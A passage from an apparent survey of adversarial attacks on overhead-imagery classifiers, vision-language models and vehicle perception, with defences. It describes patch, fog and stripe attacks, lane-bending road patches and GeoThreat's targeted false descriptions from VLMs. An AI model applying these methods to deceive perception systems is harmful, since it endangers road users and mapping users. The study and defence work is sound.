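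Resolution limits a physical attacker too. In the Zurich Summer collection of satellite images, each pixel covers 62 centimetres of ground. A car 4.5 metres long and 1.8 metres wide takes up about seven pixels by three, and any pattern on its roof finer than a pixel averages out. In a collection of aerial images of Vaihingen, a German town, each pixel covers 9 centimetres and the same car takes up about 50 pixels by 20. Czaja and colleagues mention satellite images 11.3 kilometres across. A faint pattern over such a scene is easy to add to the image file, but creating it on the ground would mean treating every field and roof for miles.

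Satellites often view the ground from almost straight above and at a nearly constant height, so an attacker can easily predict how large a pattern will appear. The weather and the seasons are harder to predict. A satellite typically takes several days to return to the same place, and by then haze may have moved in or a farmer may have harvested the crop.

People also find it harder to correct a network that mislabels terrain than one that misreads a road sign. An analyst who sees an unfamiliar valley labeled "orchard" may need an older image or a map to tell whether the label is wrong.

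### The first attacks on satellite images

Czaja and colleagues were, as far as they knew, the first to study adversarial examples in visible-light satellite images. They used Functional Map of the World, a collection of over a million images from 200 countries, labelled by how the land or building is used. They chose 66 places with at least eight usable images each, and kept only images that the network classified correctly. They then pasted a square of coloured cells, each half a metre wide, into the centre of each image. They used full access to the network to choose colours that would make it label the image "crop field", "hospital", "office building" or "park".

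Because the same square had to work on every date, the researchers added up the loss over several real images of a place. Attacks on street signs usually average over simulated views instead.

| Side of the square | Images used to design it | Given the chosen wrong class | Given any wrong class |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 m | 1 | 11.9% | 38.1% |
| 40 m | 1 | 15.5% | 43.2% |
| 50 m | 1 | 19.2% | 50.8% |
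| 30 m | 4 | 31.3% | 51.7% |
| 40 m | 4 | 44.5% | 61.5% |
| 50 m | 4 | 53.1% | 67.3% |

Using four images to design a pattern nearly tripled the targeted success rate. The true gain may be smaller, because the researchers measured success over whole sequences, including the images used for the design. A pattern that worked on one date could also fail on another. With one square in place, the network labelled a helipad "office building" in one image and "helipad" in the next, although the two images looked quite similar.

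These squares are very large, and the biggest covers 2,500 square metres, about a third of a football pitch. The study didn't include a plain square for comparison, so the last column combines the effects of the pattern and of covering the middle of the scene. The targeted results are more convincing, since a blank square would rarely make a church look like a hospital. All of these results come from tests on digital files.

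### Perturbations that fool many networks

Xu, Du and Zhang (2021), in *Assessing the Threat of Adversarial Examples on Deep Neural Networks*, attacked scene classifiers with standard methods and found that the perturbations transferred poorly between networks. Images altered to fool AlexNet, an early convolutional network, did so, but they mostly failed to fool the newer ResNet and DenseNet.

In *Universal Adversarial Examples in Remote Sensing*, Xu and Ghamisi (2022) looked for perturbations that would transfer better between networks, having noticed that the first layers of different networks respond to images in similar ways. Their attack averages ten images from different classes, then alters the image under attack until the first layers of a substitute network respond to it as they do to the average. The attack also raises the ordinary classification loss. A variant stitches together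 strips from the ten images instead of averaging them.

They call the altered images "universal" because each one fools many networks. But unlike the universal perturbations described earlier, each perturbation is made for a single image.

The table gives accuracy for scene classification and the mean F1 score for land cover. The F1 score runs from 0 to 100 and penalises both missed and falsely labelled pixels in each class. AID contains 10,000 Google Earth images in 30 classes.

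| Image collection | Network | Score on ordinary images | Score on altered images |
|---|---|---|---|
| UC Merced (scenes) | ResNet18, the substitute | 95.9 | 3.0 |
| UC Merced (scenes) | DenseNet121 | 97.0 | 17.1 |
| UC Merced (scenes) | RegNetX-8GF | 97.1 | 40.8 |
| AID (scenes) | ResNet18, the substitute | 94.8 | 0.02 |
| AID (scenes) | Inception v3 | 93.0 | 23.5 |
| Vaihingen (land cover) | FCN-8s, the substitute | 82.2 | 22.0 |
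| Vaihingen (land cover) | U-Net | 83.6 | 16.1 |
| Vaihingen (land cover) | ContextNet | 81.2 | 47.8 |
| Zurich Summer (land cover) | FCN-8s, the substitute | 79.9 | 40.5 |
| Zurich Summer (land cover) | U-Net | 80.8 | 56.6 |
| Zurich Summer (land cover) | ContextNet | 77.9 | 63.7 |

Xu and Ghamisi tested the altered scenes on 15 networks besides the substitute network used to create them. The 15 networks' accuracy fell to between 17 and 41 percent on UC Merced and between 6 and 23 percent on AID. The two new attacks transferred better than older ones. A version of the Carlini–Wagner attack computed on ResNet18 fooled Inception v3 on about 31 percent of the UC Merced images, while the new attacks fooled it on 64 and 71 percent.

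The land-cover results vary more. In Vaihingen, U-Net scored lower than the network used to compute the attack, but in Zurich it kept most of its score. The errors also followed a pattern. One network labelled most of the altered Vaihingen images "low vegetation" and most of the altered Zurich images "building". The tests used only five images from each town, though each image has a million pixels or more.

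Xu and Ghamisi suggest that networks resist adversarial examples better if they take the wider scene into account, as ContextNet does, but their results only partly support this. PSPNet, another design that pools information from the whole image, lost 12 points in Zurich but 62 in Vaihingen.

The study used the near-infrared, red and green bands for both towns. It altered the image files directly and did not restrict the changes to combinations of band values that a real material could produce.

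### FogFool: a perturbation in the shape of fog

Haze is common in satellite images, so it can disguise a perturbation better than faint speckle, which has no natural cause. In *Cloud Adversarial Example Generation for Remote Sensing Image Classification*, Ma, Feng and colleagues (2024) hid perturbations in artificial clouds, but their method could not target a chosen class. In *Physically-Induced Atmospheric Adversarial Perturbations*, Zhuang, Xie and colleagues (April 2026) introduced FogFool, which uses fog and can target a chosen class.

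The fog starts as Perlin noise, a computer graphics technique for generating patterns that vary smoothly. A program lays a grid over the image and gives each grid corner an arrow $g$ in a random direction. For each pixel, it takes the offset $d$ from each of the four surrounding corners and computes $d \cdot g$, which is positive if the pixel lies ahead of the arrow and negative if it lies behind. It then blends the four values, giving nearer corners more weight according to the curve $6t^5 - 15t^4 + 10t^3$, where $t$ runs from 0 to 1 across a grid cell. The curve is flat at both ends, which prevents visible seams between cells.

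A single layer of this noise, written $f$, looks like soft blobs. Real fog has both broad banks and fine wisps, so the program adds up six layers, each with twice the detail and half the strength of the one before:

$$\text{fog}(u,v) = \sum_{k=0}^{5} 2^{-k} f(2^k u,\, 2^k v)$$

The result is the starting point for a fog mask $C$, with values between 0 and 1. The program whitens the mask and mixes it with the image $x$:

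$$F = 0.8\,C + 0.2, \qquad x' = 0.6\,F + 0.4\,x$$

The attacker then optimises the mask directly, leaving the arrows and the grid unchanged. They compute the gradient of the network's loss with respect to every value in $C$, move each value by one brightness step in the direction that helps the attack, and smooth the mask slightly. FogFool repeats this 20 times.

The study sets no perturbation budget, but its formulas show roughly how much the attack changes an image. Only 40 percent of the original image remains in the mixture, so a light road at 0.7 and a dark roof at 0.2, which differ by 0.5 in the original, differ by only 0.2 under even fog. The computed perturbation is much smaller. Twenty updates can move a mask value by at most 20 brightness steps, and 48 percent of that movement (0.6 × 0.8) reaches the image, or at most 9.6 steps. FogFool therefore combines a thick layer of ordinary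 fog with a computed perturbation about as large as those in other digital attacks.

Zhuang and colleagues tested eight convolutional networks on the UC Merced image collection and the larger NWPU-RESISC45, from which they removed the "cloud" class. With ordinary, unoptimised fog at the density used, most networks kept over 90 percent of their normal accuracy. For the transfer test, they optimised the fog against three networks together and tried it on the other five.

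| Test | UC Merced | NWPU-RESISC45 |
|---|---|---|
| Untargeted, FogFool | 96.8% | 99.96% |
| Untargeted, projected gradient descent | 99.8% | 99.97% |
| Targeted, FogFool | 97.7% | 99.9% |
| Targeted, projected gradient descent | 98.0% | 99.8% |
| Transfer, FogFool | 51.6% | 83.7% |
| Transfer, best of seven other methods | 50.6% | 76.3% |

When the attacker has full access to the network, fog works about as well as ordinary perturbations. On UC Merced, targeted attacks succeed slightly more often than untargeted ones, even though every targeted success also counts as an untargeted success. The untargeted search must have missed some errors.

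Zhuang and colleagues emphasise FogFool's transfer results. On the larger collection, it beat the other methods on all five unfamiliar networks. On UC Merced, its narrow average lead comes from AlexNet, which it fooled 44.2 percent of the time, compared with 19.4 percent for the strongest rival. Without AlexNet, FogFool averages 53 percent and that rival 58. Zhuang and colleagues attribute the transfer to the broad, smooth structure of fog, which may disturb features that many networks share. They did not test vision transformers.

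The wrong answers followed patterns. ResNet50 often chose "golf course", DenseNet201 often chose "river", and all the networks tended to mistake chaparral, a dry scrubland, for forest. In *Adversarial Example in Remote Sensing Image Recognition*, Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2019) had found that ordinary perturbations similarly tended to make networks confuse related classes.

Zhuang and colleagues call the fog "physically plausible", but they blended all of it into image files and describe no way of shaping fog in the air. Real fog drifts, whereas the computed part of the pattern has to line up with particular pixels. The results show that a network can misread an image that seems to have been taken on a hazy day, but not that anyone could hide a place by releasing fog over it.

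### GeoThreat: false descriptions of overhead images

A vision-language model answers questions about an image in words, so an attacker can try to change a whole description instead of a single label. *GeoThreat* (Fu, Bai and colleagues, July 2026) tested this on overhead images. The attack starts with two images, such as a residential area and a parking lot, and alters the first until models describe it as if it were the second.

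The attacker has no access to the models under attack and uses five substitutes from CLIP, a family of networks trained to match pictures with captions. Each substitute cuts an image into tiles and turns it into one list of numbers for the whole scene and one for each tile. GeoThreat minimises

$$L = \left(1 - \cos(z, z^t)\right) + \lambda\left(1 - \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \cos(z_i, r_i)\right)$$

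averaged over the five substitutes. Here $z$ and $z^t$ are the whole-scene lists for the altered image and the target image, and cos is their cosine similarity. The second term does the same for individual tiles. It uses the $N$ tiles that most influence the similarity to the target, half of the total, and compares each tile's list $z_i$ with $r_i$, a weighted average of the target's tiles that favours the most similar ones. The constant $\lambda$ sets the balance between scene and tiles. The budget was 16/255.

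Fu and colleagues made 500 pairs of images from UC Merced and SIRI-WHU, another collection of overhead scenes, and asked each model for a one-sentence description. A language model then scored how closely each model's description of the altered image matched its description of the target. A score above 0.5 out of 1 counted as a success, a threshold that unaltered images never reached.

| Model | UC Merced altered towards SIRI-WHU | Best earlier method | SIRI-WHU altered towards UC Merced | Best earlier method |
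|---|---|---|---|---|
| InstructBLIP | 88.0% | 64.4% | 88.0% | 72.6% |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 73.2% | 47.2% | 80.8% | 54.8% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 78.6% | 64.8% | 83.0% | 70.2% |
| GPT-5-mini | 50.0% | 29.6% | 70.6% | 39.4% |
| GeoChat | 72.0% | 45.2% | 75.0% | 55.2% |
| TeoChat | 70.8% | 59.8% | 72.6% | 61.4% |

GeoChat and TeoChat specialise in overhead images, and GPT-5-mini is a commercial model from 2025. These are high rates for targeted attacks on unfamiliar models, but the attack budget was large and some of the attacked models were fairly similar to the substitutes. LLaVA-1.5, for example, uses a CLIP encoder to process images. GPT-5-mini, whose internals are not public, was the most resistant in both directions but gave the false description at least half the time.

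Matching the tiles improved the attack less than using several substitute models did. When the researchers matched only the whole scene, the attack succeeded on 61.8 percent of images with LLaVA-1.5, 66.6 percent with TeoChat and 42.2 percent with GPT-5-mini. The full method, which also matches the tiles, raised these rates by 4 to 11 percentage points. An older attack fooled InstructBLIP 6 to 22 percent of the time with one substitute model and 42 percent of the time with all five.

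Fu and colleagues also asked the same six models and Gemini-2.5-Flash to classify images from AID. Their attack again had the highest success rate on every model. They found the two specialised models more vulnerable than the rest in this test, but not in the description test, where InstructBLIP gave false descriptions more often than either. All the attacks used digital files.

### Printed patterns photographed from the air

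Outdoor tests are rare. According to *ColorFD* (2026), which describes a patch attack on overhead object detectors, researchers have evaluated even their physical methods mostly in digital images. An early exception is *Physical Adversarial Attacks on an Aerial Imagery Object Detector* (2021), in which Du and colleagues printed patches to hide cars from a detector, placed them on and around real cars, and photographed them from above. They found that the attack carried over to real scenes.

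Woo and Lee (2026), in *Digital-to-Physical Transfer of Adversarial Patches for Aerial Vehicle Detection*, compared a patch on a car's roof with one on the ground around the car. The roof patch measured about 1.2 by 0.8 metres. The ground patch consisted of three strips, each 3.2 metres long and 20 centimetres wide. The cameras were about 40 metres above a side street and 60 metres above a car park. The attacker knew the weights of the detector, YOLOv3. The caption to the physical results cites earlier work by Du and colleagues, so the two studies may not be independent tests.

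| Pattern | Detection score in digital images (56.2 without a patch) | Fall in object score, digital | Object score that remained, printed, side street |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computed, on the roof | 6.0 | 73% | 20–34% |
| Computed, around the car | 7.5 | 86% | 43–75% |
| Random, on the roof | 20.0 | 29% | – |
| Random, around the car | 27.3 | 21% | – |

In digital images, the strips lowered the object score most, but on real ground the roof patch worked better. Woo and Lee attribute this to the roof patch being more consistently visible. Lighting and setting also mattered. In the car park, a roof patch cut the object score to 21 percent of its original value in shade, but only to 75 percent in one sunny test. A reduced score hides the car only if it falls below the detector's threshold.

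Random patches account for more of the digital result than Woo and Lee suggest. A random pattern on the roof cut the detection score from 56 to 20, and the computed pattern lowered it by another 14 points. Their conclusion that simulated weather doesn't help in designing patches also depends on which score is used. Patches designed with simulated weather lowered the object score less, but they lowered the detection score more in every placement.

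Lian and colleagues showed in *CBA* (2023) that a patch in the background can suppress detection of a vehicle without touching it. Their earlier paper, *Benchmarking Adversarial Patch Against Aerial Detection* (2022), assembled a set of comparable tests. Other researchers have tried to make patches less conspicuous, for instance by making them look like rust.

Shrestha, Mahima and Perera (2026), in *Printability-Constrained Adversarial Decals for Near-Nadir Aerial Perception*, are much less optimistic about what a printed pattern can do. They designed decals for vehicle roofs, using only colours that they had measured on their own printer. The number of decal cells that blend into one image pixel, in each direction, is

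$$\rho = \frac{R\,g}{s}$$

where $R$ is the number of cells along one side, $s$ is the length of that side and $g$ is the width of ground that one pixel covers. For a 2-metre decal with 256 cells per side and pixels of 5.6 centimetres, $\rho$ is about 7. The camera sees the decal as only about 36 pixels by 36, so the researchers removed finer detail during the design.

In simulated images, a printable decal succeeded 12.7 percent of the time against SegFormer-B0, a segmentation network to which the attacker had full access. A plain grey square of the same size succeeded 8.2 percent of the time, and a decal made without the printing limits succeeded 26.5 percent of the time. Results on other segmentation networks ranged from under 2 percent to 78 percent. On four object detectors, the computed pattern did at most 2.6 points better than a comparison decal.

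The main obstacle was making one decal work on every vehicle, at every height and position. When Shrestha and colleagues designed a separate decal for each of 24 images, all 24 succeeded. Without printing limits, these decals also made the network miss 47 percent of the vehicle's pixels outside the decal. A single unrestricted decal for all vehicles made it miss only 6.5 percent of those pixels in the same images, and a single printable one 3 percent. An image in which a patch hides a whole vehicle is therefore weak evidence that a patch printed once and reused would do the same.

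Shrestha and colleagues then printed decals, photographed them, and detected no effect. But the test was so small that the true success rate could be as high as 13.3 percent. The simulation had predicted 12.1 percent, so the test could not show whether printing had weakened the decals. Shrestha and colleagues point out that Hartnett and colleagues, who also printed patches for overhead detectors, found the attack much harder than earlier work had suggested.

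### Defences for overhead images

The simplest defences clean the image before the network processes it. Zhuang and colleagues tested two. JPEG compression, which discards fine detail, cut FogFool's success rate on ResNet50 from 96.6 to 30.1 percent and that of projected gradient descent from 100 to 21.6 percent. Total variation minimisation drops some pixels and rebuilds a smoother image from the rest. On DenseNet121, it cut the success rate of projected gradient descent from 100 to 23.8 percent, but that of FogFool only from 96.5 to 68.3 percent.

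The JPEG result suggests that FogFool depends on fine detail more than its smooth appearance implies. The second result is harder to interpret because the defence itself might cause some of the remaining errors. Fog lowers the contrast of an image, and smoothing may then erase what the network needs. The attacker did not prepare for the cleaning step in either test, so both defences might do worse against an adaptive attack.

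Other defences change the network or use a second network to repair the image. Fu and colleagues describe several. One combines adversarial training with image reconstruction for scene classifiers, and another restores altered images with a diffusion model, a type of image generator. For drones, one group treats a patch as an obstruction and tries to recover the object beneath it. Fu and colleagues do not compare the scores of these defences or test any of them against GeoThreat.

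Satellites photograph the same place repeatedly, so the labels a network gives it on different dates can be compared, a check that most street cameras don't allow. In the experiments of Czaja and colleagues, a 30-metre square designed on one image caused errors in 38 percent of the images, so the most common label over several dates would often still be right. A 50-metre square designed on four images caused errors in 67 percent, so the most common label would be wrong in many places. Comparing new images with those taken before the alteration would avoid this problem, but it would also flag ordinary changes such as new buildings. Adding a second type of sensor, such as radar or laser scanning, would force the attacker to find materials that mislead both.

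## Altered roads, ground and distances seen from vehicles and robots

A moving vehicle acts on its labels within a fraction of a second, whereas a mapping service has time to correct a wrong land-cover label before anyone relies on it. The vehicle's movement also changes what its camera records next, so a false reading may disappear in the next frame or steer the vehicle to a place where the next reading is worse.

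### From pixels to steering and brakes

A driving system usually works in three stages. Perception networks label the ground, find lane lines and free space, detect objects and estimate distances. Planning software uses the results to choose a path and speed, and control software turns the plan into steering and braking commands. Lopez Pellicer, Angelov and Suri point out in *Securing (Vision-Based) Autonomous Systems* that each stage feeds the next with little human oversight, so a perception error can cause a wrong movement.

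The consequences depend on the direction of the error. If a network labels a ditch as free ground, the vehicle may drive into it. If it labels free ground as an obstacle, the vehicle brakes or swerves for no reason, which is harmless in an empty field but dangerous on a motorway. Palazzo, Guastella and colleagues (2020), in *Domain Adaptation for Outdoor Robot Traversability Estimation from RGB data*, took this difference into account when they trained a network for an outdoor robot. They divided each image into nine vertical strips and gave each strip a score $t$ from 0 to 1 for how far up the image the robot could drive before it met an obstacle. If the network's estimate is $\tilde{t}$, the loss for one image is

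$$\sum_{j=1}^{9}\left[(t_j-\tilde{t}_j)^2 + \alpha \max(0,\, \tilde{t}_j-t_j)^2\right]$$

The second term applies only when the network overestimates the free distance. Suppose $\alpha$ is 1 and a strip's true score is 0.5. An estimate of 0.7 adds 0.08 to the loss, but an estimate of 0.3 adds only 0.04, so training favours underestimates, which lead to early stops. This is a precaution against ordinary errors, but an attacker could still compute a perturbation that raises the estimates.

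Many false readings never affect the vehicle's movement, because later stages combine information from many frames. *Experimental Evaluation of Security Attacks on Self-Driving Car Platforms* (2026) cites research in which attacks that caused over 70 percent misdetection could still fail to change the whole system's driving. But errors can also grow. In a closed-loop test, as on a real road, the vehicle's response to one image determines the next, and *AD$^2$* (2026) warns that this can make errors cascade. It also notes that researchers have done very little closed-loop testing of attacks on end-to-end systems, which learn perception and planning together.

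### False free space in a corridor

Free-space segmentation marks the part of an image where a robot can safely drive. An, Sevastopoulos and Makedon attacked three networks that do this indoors in *Enhancing Robustness of Indoor Robotic Navigation with Free-Space Segmentation Models* (2024). They collected images by remotely driving a wheeled robot around university buildings. A program labelled a view as clear if the wheels had kept turning fast enough and a laser scanner had found nothing within 1.2 metres. The researchers trained the networks on clear views and tested them on harder ones where people, chairs or tables took up some of the floor.

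The attack used projected gradient descent with a budget of 0.01, or about 2.5 brightness steps if pixel values run from 0 to 1. The results were scored by mean intersection over union. For each class, this measure divides the number of pixels that have the class in both the network's map and the true map by the number that have it in either. It then averages over the classes, so a perfect map scores 1.

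| Network | Ordinary images | Under attack | Under attack, after adversarial training | Under attack, after adversarial training with a hidden-layer loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SegFormer | 0.881 | 0.787 | 0.835 | 0.865 |
| DeepLabv3 | 0.862 | 0.738 | 0.801 | 0.836 |
| PSPNet | 0.856 | 0.730 | 0.814 | 0.828 |

The attack lowered the scores by only 0.09 to 0.13, far less than comparable attacks lower the accuracy of image classifiers. But an average over all pixels is a poor measure of safety, which depends on where the errors are. In some images the attack extended the predicted free space into walls and obstacles, and in others it made the network label free floor as obstacles. Mislabeling a narrow strip at the foot of a wall as floor barely changes the score but could cause a collision.

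The last column shows the defence that An and colleagues propose. Ordinary adversarial training corrects only the network's final output. They added a second loss, $l_h$, which measures how differently the hidden layers respond to an image and its altered version:

$$l_{\text{total}} = L + \lambda\, l_h$$

The extra loss is meant to stop the perturbation's effect from growing as it passes through the layers. Adversarial training alone recovered between half and two-thirds of the lost score, and adding this loss raised the recovery to about four-fifths. In the example images, it was especially good at removing false free space. Values of the constant $\lambda$ up to 1 could help, but at 10 performance collapsed, probably because the hidden layers had become too uniform to tell floor from obstacles.

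The defence also failed in one of the published examples, a cluttered scene with thin-legged chairs. An and colleagues blame the chairs' resemblance to free floor, but the undefended network had misread that scene even without an attack. They tested only on stored images, so the results don't show whether a robot would have hit anything. They also used the same kind of attack in testing as in training, and they report no scores for the defended networks on ordinary images.

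### A dirty patch that bends the lane

Lane centring, a common driver-assistance feature, steers a car to keep it in the middle of its lane. A network finds the lane lines in each camera frame, and the software fits curves to them, plans a path midway between them and calculates a steering angle. *Dirty Road Can Attack* (Sato, Shen and colleagues, 2020) investigated whether an altered patch of road surface could make such a system steer a car out of its lane. Researchers at the Chinese company Tencent had earlier made a Tesla follow fake lane lines of white stickers, but the road surface had no real lines.

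Fooling the network in a single frame barely moves the car. In the system Sato and colleagues tested, the steering angle could change by at most 0.25 degrees every 10 milliseconds, or 1.25 degrees per frame. Even if a false lane required a 90-degree turn, a car at 45 miles per hour would move sideways by at most 0.3 millimetres before the next frame.

The sideways movement builds up quickly, however, if the attack keeps working. In a simplified model, each frame adds another 1.25 degrees, so the sideways acceleration increases in equal steps. The car then moves $0.3k^2$ millimetres sideways during frame $k$, and after $n$ frames it has moved

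$$0.3\sum_{k=1}^{n}k^2 = 0.3 \times \frac{n(n+1)(2n+1)}{6} \text{ millimetres}$$

This comes to about 30 centimetres of sideways movement after 14 frames (0.7 seconds) and 74 centimetres after 19 frames (0.95 seconds). Sato and colleagues calculated that a car leaves its lane after moving 28.5 centimetres sideways on a local road or 73.5 centimetres on a highway. They counted an attack as successful only if the car left its lane within 2.5 seconds, the average time a driver takes to react to a hazard.

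An attack over many frames is difficult to compute, because each steering movement changes the camera's view of the patch. Sato and colleagues used a model of the car's motion to predict its position after each movement, then warped recorded images to show the road from that position. They also needed a new objective, because the attack had to change the shape of the detected lane rather than the probability of a label, as attacks on classifiers do. They couldn't compute gradients through the steering software, so they used a function that measures how far the detected lane bends. The patch contained only shades of grey, resembled dirt on a road repair, and left the real lane lines visible.

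In tests on 80 scenarios taken from recordings of real drives, the attack succeeded at least 97.5 percent of the time. It took no more than 0.903 seconds on average, so even an attentive driver would usually react too late. In a simulator, the car hit a concrete barrier or an oncoming truck every time.

The researchers also tested a real car by injecting a recorded trace of the attack into its system. The car hit dummy obstacles in all ten trials, although its automatic emergency braking was on. The trials show that a false lane reading can cause a collision despite the car's other safety features, but they don't show how reliably a real patch would produce that reading. Ten collisions in ten trials are also compatible with a true collision rate as low as about 74 percent.

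These success rates are much higher than those of the stickers tested on commercial cars, but Sato and colleagues designed their patch with full knowledge of the target system and the road, and they assumed that the car had no traffic close ahead. Their results show how much damage a well-informed attacker could do to one system, but are weaker evidence about an attacker who doesn't know which car will come along.

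### Why stripes confuse a pair of cameras

A vehicle has to know how far away things are. A network that estimates depth from a single camera relies on learned cues such as perspective, so it can assign a picture of a hole the depth of a real one. *Stereo Anywhere* (2024) introduces a collection of 26 scenes with flat patterns that easily fool single-camera methods, including apparent holes in walls and floors.

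Stereo depth estimation avoids this problem by measuring distance with two cameras side by side. An object appears at slightly different positions in the two images, and the shift is larger for closer objects. If the cameras are a distance $B$ apart and have a focal length of $f$ pixels, an object with a shift of $d$ pixels is at a distance of

$$Z = \frac{fB}{d}$$

If the cameras are 10 centimetres apart and have a focal length of 800 pixels, a van 9.4 metres away shifts by 8.5 pixels between their images.

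To find the shift, the software takes a small block of pixels from the left image and slides it along the same row of the right image. It computes a matching cost $C(x,d)$ for each candidate shift $d$ at position $x$ and chooses the shift with the lowest cost. *DepthVanish* (2025) explains why repeating patterns cause trouble. If a pattern repeats every $s$ pixels, then for any whole number $n$

$$C(x,d) \approx C(x,\, d+ns)$$

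The stripes look alike, so the software can match the wrong pair. If the van's stripes repeat every 3.5 pixels, shifts of 5, 8.5 and 12 pixels all match well, and these correspond to distances of 16, 9.4 and 6.7 metres.

A camera's pixel grid can make a false match look better than the true one, because many programs first compare whole-pixel shifts and then refine the best one. In the example, the stripes line up exactly at shifts of 5 and 12 pixels but are half a pixel out at 8 or 9, so the program picks a false distance even though it is working as designed. Calibration can have a similar effect, because the software warps both images to line up their rows before matching, which can move the stripes by a fraction of a pixel.

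### The stereo experiments of 2026

In *Illusion of Depth*, Bhupathiraju, Ishizue and colleagues (2026) traced the vulnerability to pixel sampling and calibration. They found that an attacker can use simple repeating patterns to control precisely how far away a real obstacle appears. On the ZED2, a commercial stereo camera, they could make obstacles appear up to 20 metres farther away or 12 metres closer.

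The false distances are also uneven in the stripe example. An error of 3.5 pixels can make the van appear 6.6 metres farther away or only 2.7 metres closer, because distance is inversely proportional to the shift. Overestimating the distance to an obstacle may cause a late stop or a collision, and underestimating it may cause sudden braking.

The University of Florida's *Simple visual patterns can trick AI-powered vehicles and robots, UF research finds* (2026) describes how researchers made part of a vehicle appear closer than it was by projecting a checkerboard-like pattern onto its back. A half-second attack was enough to trigger emergency braking in a popular autonomous driving framework. In a simulator, the attack worked at speeds of up to 40 kilometres per hour, at which a car travels about 5.6 metres in half a second. At motorway speeds, it would travel two or three times as far.

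Unlike in almost all the other attacks described so far, the attacker here doesn't compute a pattern from a network's gradients. Two of the methods that Bhupathiraju and colleagues fooled, block matching and semi-global block matching, are algorithms with no trained weights, so fragile features and overlapping feature directions can't explain their errors. Those errors come from how the cameras sample a pattern and how the software matches it.

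The stereo-depth neural networks PSMNet, MoCha-Stereo and UniMatch were similarly vulnerable. Such networks learn to compare the two images, but better training can't recover information that the images don't contain. The researchers also report effects on a second commercial camera, the Intel RealSense D435, and on a system that combines stereo images with laser measurements.

Sara Rampazzi, who led the research, told the University of Florida that this kind of error can happen naturally, for example with the regular stripes of a fence. The fence would not be an adversarial example under the definition Goodfellow uses, because nobody designed it to mislead a camera, but it might make the vehicle brake just as hard.

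Repeating a pattern doesn't always fool a stereo system, though. *DepthVanish* reports that a plain repeated patch had almost no effect, with an estimated depth of 7.1 metres for a true distance of 7. The attack became much stronger when regular gaps separated the repeated textures, forming a grid. Bhupathiraju and colleagues, in contrast, found that a small, well-placed pattern could be enough. The two teams tested different patterns and systems, so their results don't contradict each other, but they show that stripes are more dangerous to some stereo systems than to others.

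*Pixel-Optimization-Free Patch Attack on Stereo Depth Estimation* (2025) may help explain the benefit of gaps. It describes a way to search for effective patterns without adjusting individual pixels. Repeated blocks and dense hollow shapes kept appearing in attacks on different networks. The blocks create false matches early in the process, while the hollow shapes interfere with a later step that relies on neighbouring points usually lying at similar distances. Because many networks use both steps, the patterns also worked well on networks that the search had not used.

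Attackers can also hide a whole vehicle from stereo cameras by computing a texture for its surface. In *Cheating Stereo Matching in Full-Scale*, Zhao, Huai and colleagues used machine learning, which the stripes do not require, to design a texture meant to blend a car into its background in the depth map.

### A defence based on similarity scores

Bhupathiraju and colleagues found that existing defences did not stop their attack. They propose detecting and suppressing false depths using the similarity scores that stereo software computes during matching. One candidate shift usually matches much better than the rest on an ordinary surface, but several match almost equally well on stripes, which is a sign that the chosen distance may be wrong.

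The University of Florida describes a software change that helps conventional algorithms recognise repeated patterns and stops them from selecting an incorrect depth. The researchers also modified neural networks to respond differently to such patterns. They tested the defences in simulation and with a real vehicle and sensors at a controlled site.

The approach addresses the cause of the error, so it should help with fences as well as attacks. Training a network on more pictures of stripes would cover only the patterns someone had thought to include. But suppressing a false distance doesn't reveal the true one if the matches are equally good. The vehicle then has to use other evidence, such as the object's edges or a different sensor, or slow down. An attacker who knew about the check would look for a pattern with one false match that is clearly better than the others.

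### Ghost objects, lasers and heat

An attacker can also make a vehicle detect an object where there is only road. Wang, He and colleagues did this in *Invisible Triggers, Visible Threats!* with posters designed to resemble the road surface. They attacked 3D object detectors, which identify objects and estimate their positions in space. One network generated the posters, and another scored how closely they resembled more than 2,000 drone photographs of roads. The researchers then adjusted each poster to its scene.

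Researchers inserted a 2-by-4-metre poster into recorded driving images, 7 to 10 metres from the vehicle, and made 2,000 attempts on each of six detectors. An attempt succeeded if the detector reported an object within 2 metres of the poster's centre. Posters computed for the attack succeeded 37 to 63 percent of the time. Random posters succeeded 1 to 8 percent of the time, and posters showing a photograph of a real vehicle succeeded 6 to 45 percent of the time.

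The benefit of using a computed pattern instead of a photograph varied greatly between detectors. On one detector, the computed posters succeeded 44.5 percent of the time and the photographs 6.3 percent, but on another the figures were 49.1 and 45.1 percent. The test was lenient, since it counted objects with a confidence as low as 10 percent. When the ghost object had to be within half a metre of the poster's centre, the success rate fell to between 8 and 29 percent. All these figures come from edited images, although Wang, He and colleagues also tested posters in the real world. They acknowledge that a driving system would probably dismiss a ghost that appeared in only one or two frames.

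LiDAR sensors measure distance by firing laser pulses and timing their return, so paint and posters are less likely to mislead them. Attackers can make real objects disappear or false ones appear by aiming their own laser pulses at the sensor. A pulse that arrives 10 nanoseconds early makes a point seem 1.5 metres closer. Researchers have also built objects whose shapes LiDAR detectors miss. Wang, He and colleagues consider both kinds of attack less flexible than posters because they typically require complex equipment, such as laser diodes or industrial 3D printers.

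*DoubleStar* (2021) describes an attack that misleads stereo cameras with strong light sources. These can also create lens flare, and the matching software may treat two different bright spots as the same object and compute a nearby obstacle that doesn't exist. Heat can similarly mislead the thermal cameras that some vehicles use to find pedestrians at night. Parker (2026), in *Not a Software Bug or Hack*, reports on a study in which heat sources hid pedestrians, created false obstacles or left ghost images that lasted for minutes.

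### Attacks that reach the planned path

The newest driving models combine perception, reasoning and planning. *ReasonBreak* (2026) tests attacks on two such models, Alpamayo1 and Alpamayo1.5, which produce written reasoning as well as a driving path. The tests were closed-loop, meaning that each model's actions affected the images it received later.

| Target of the attack | Success on Alpamayo1 | Success on Alpamayo1.5 |
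|---|---|---|
| The planned path | 72.0% | 48.0% |
| The meaning of the reasoning | 48.0–62.0% | 40.0–44.0% |

The newer model resisted these attacks better, but it was more vulnerable to attacks that slowed its reasoning. Attempts to block the reasoning completely never succeeded on either model. An attack could count as successful without causing a crash. Some runs were already unsafe without an attack, and in those runs the attacks made the vehicle enter the wrong lane or leave the road sooner. Researchers therefore also need to count how often the vehicle fails without an attack to judge how dangerous an attack is.

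The timing of an attack also matters, because a false distance does little harm on an empty road but may cause a collision in dense traffic. *Runtime Stealthy Perception Attacks* (2023) describes an attack on adaptive cruise control, which keeps a car at a set distance from the vehicle ahead. The attack changes the camera data only at the most critical moments. The tests used a real car, a driving simulator and recorded data, and accounted for emergency braking and intervention by a human driver. Unlike a patch on the road, this attack requires access to the car's camera data.

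### Forests, Mars and the Moon

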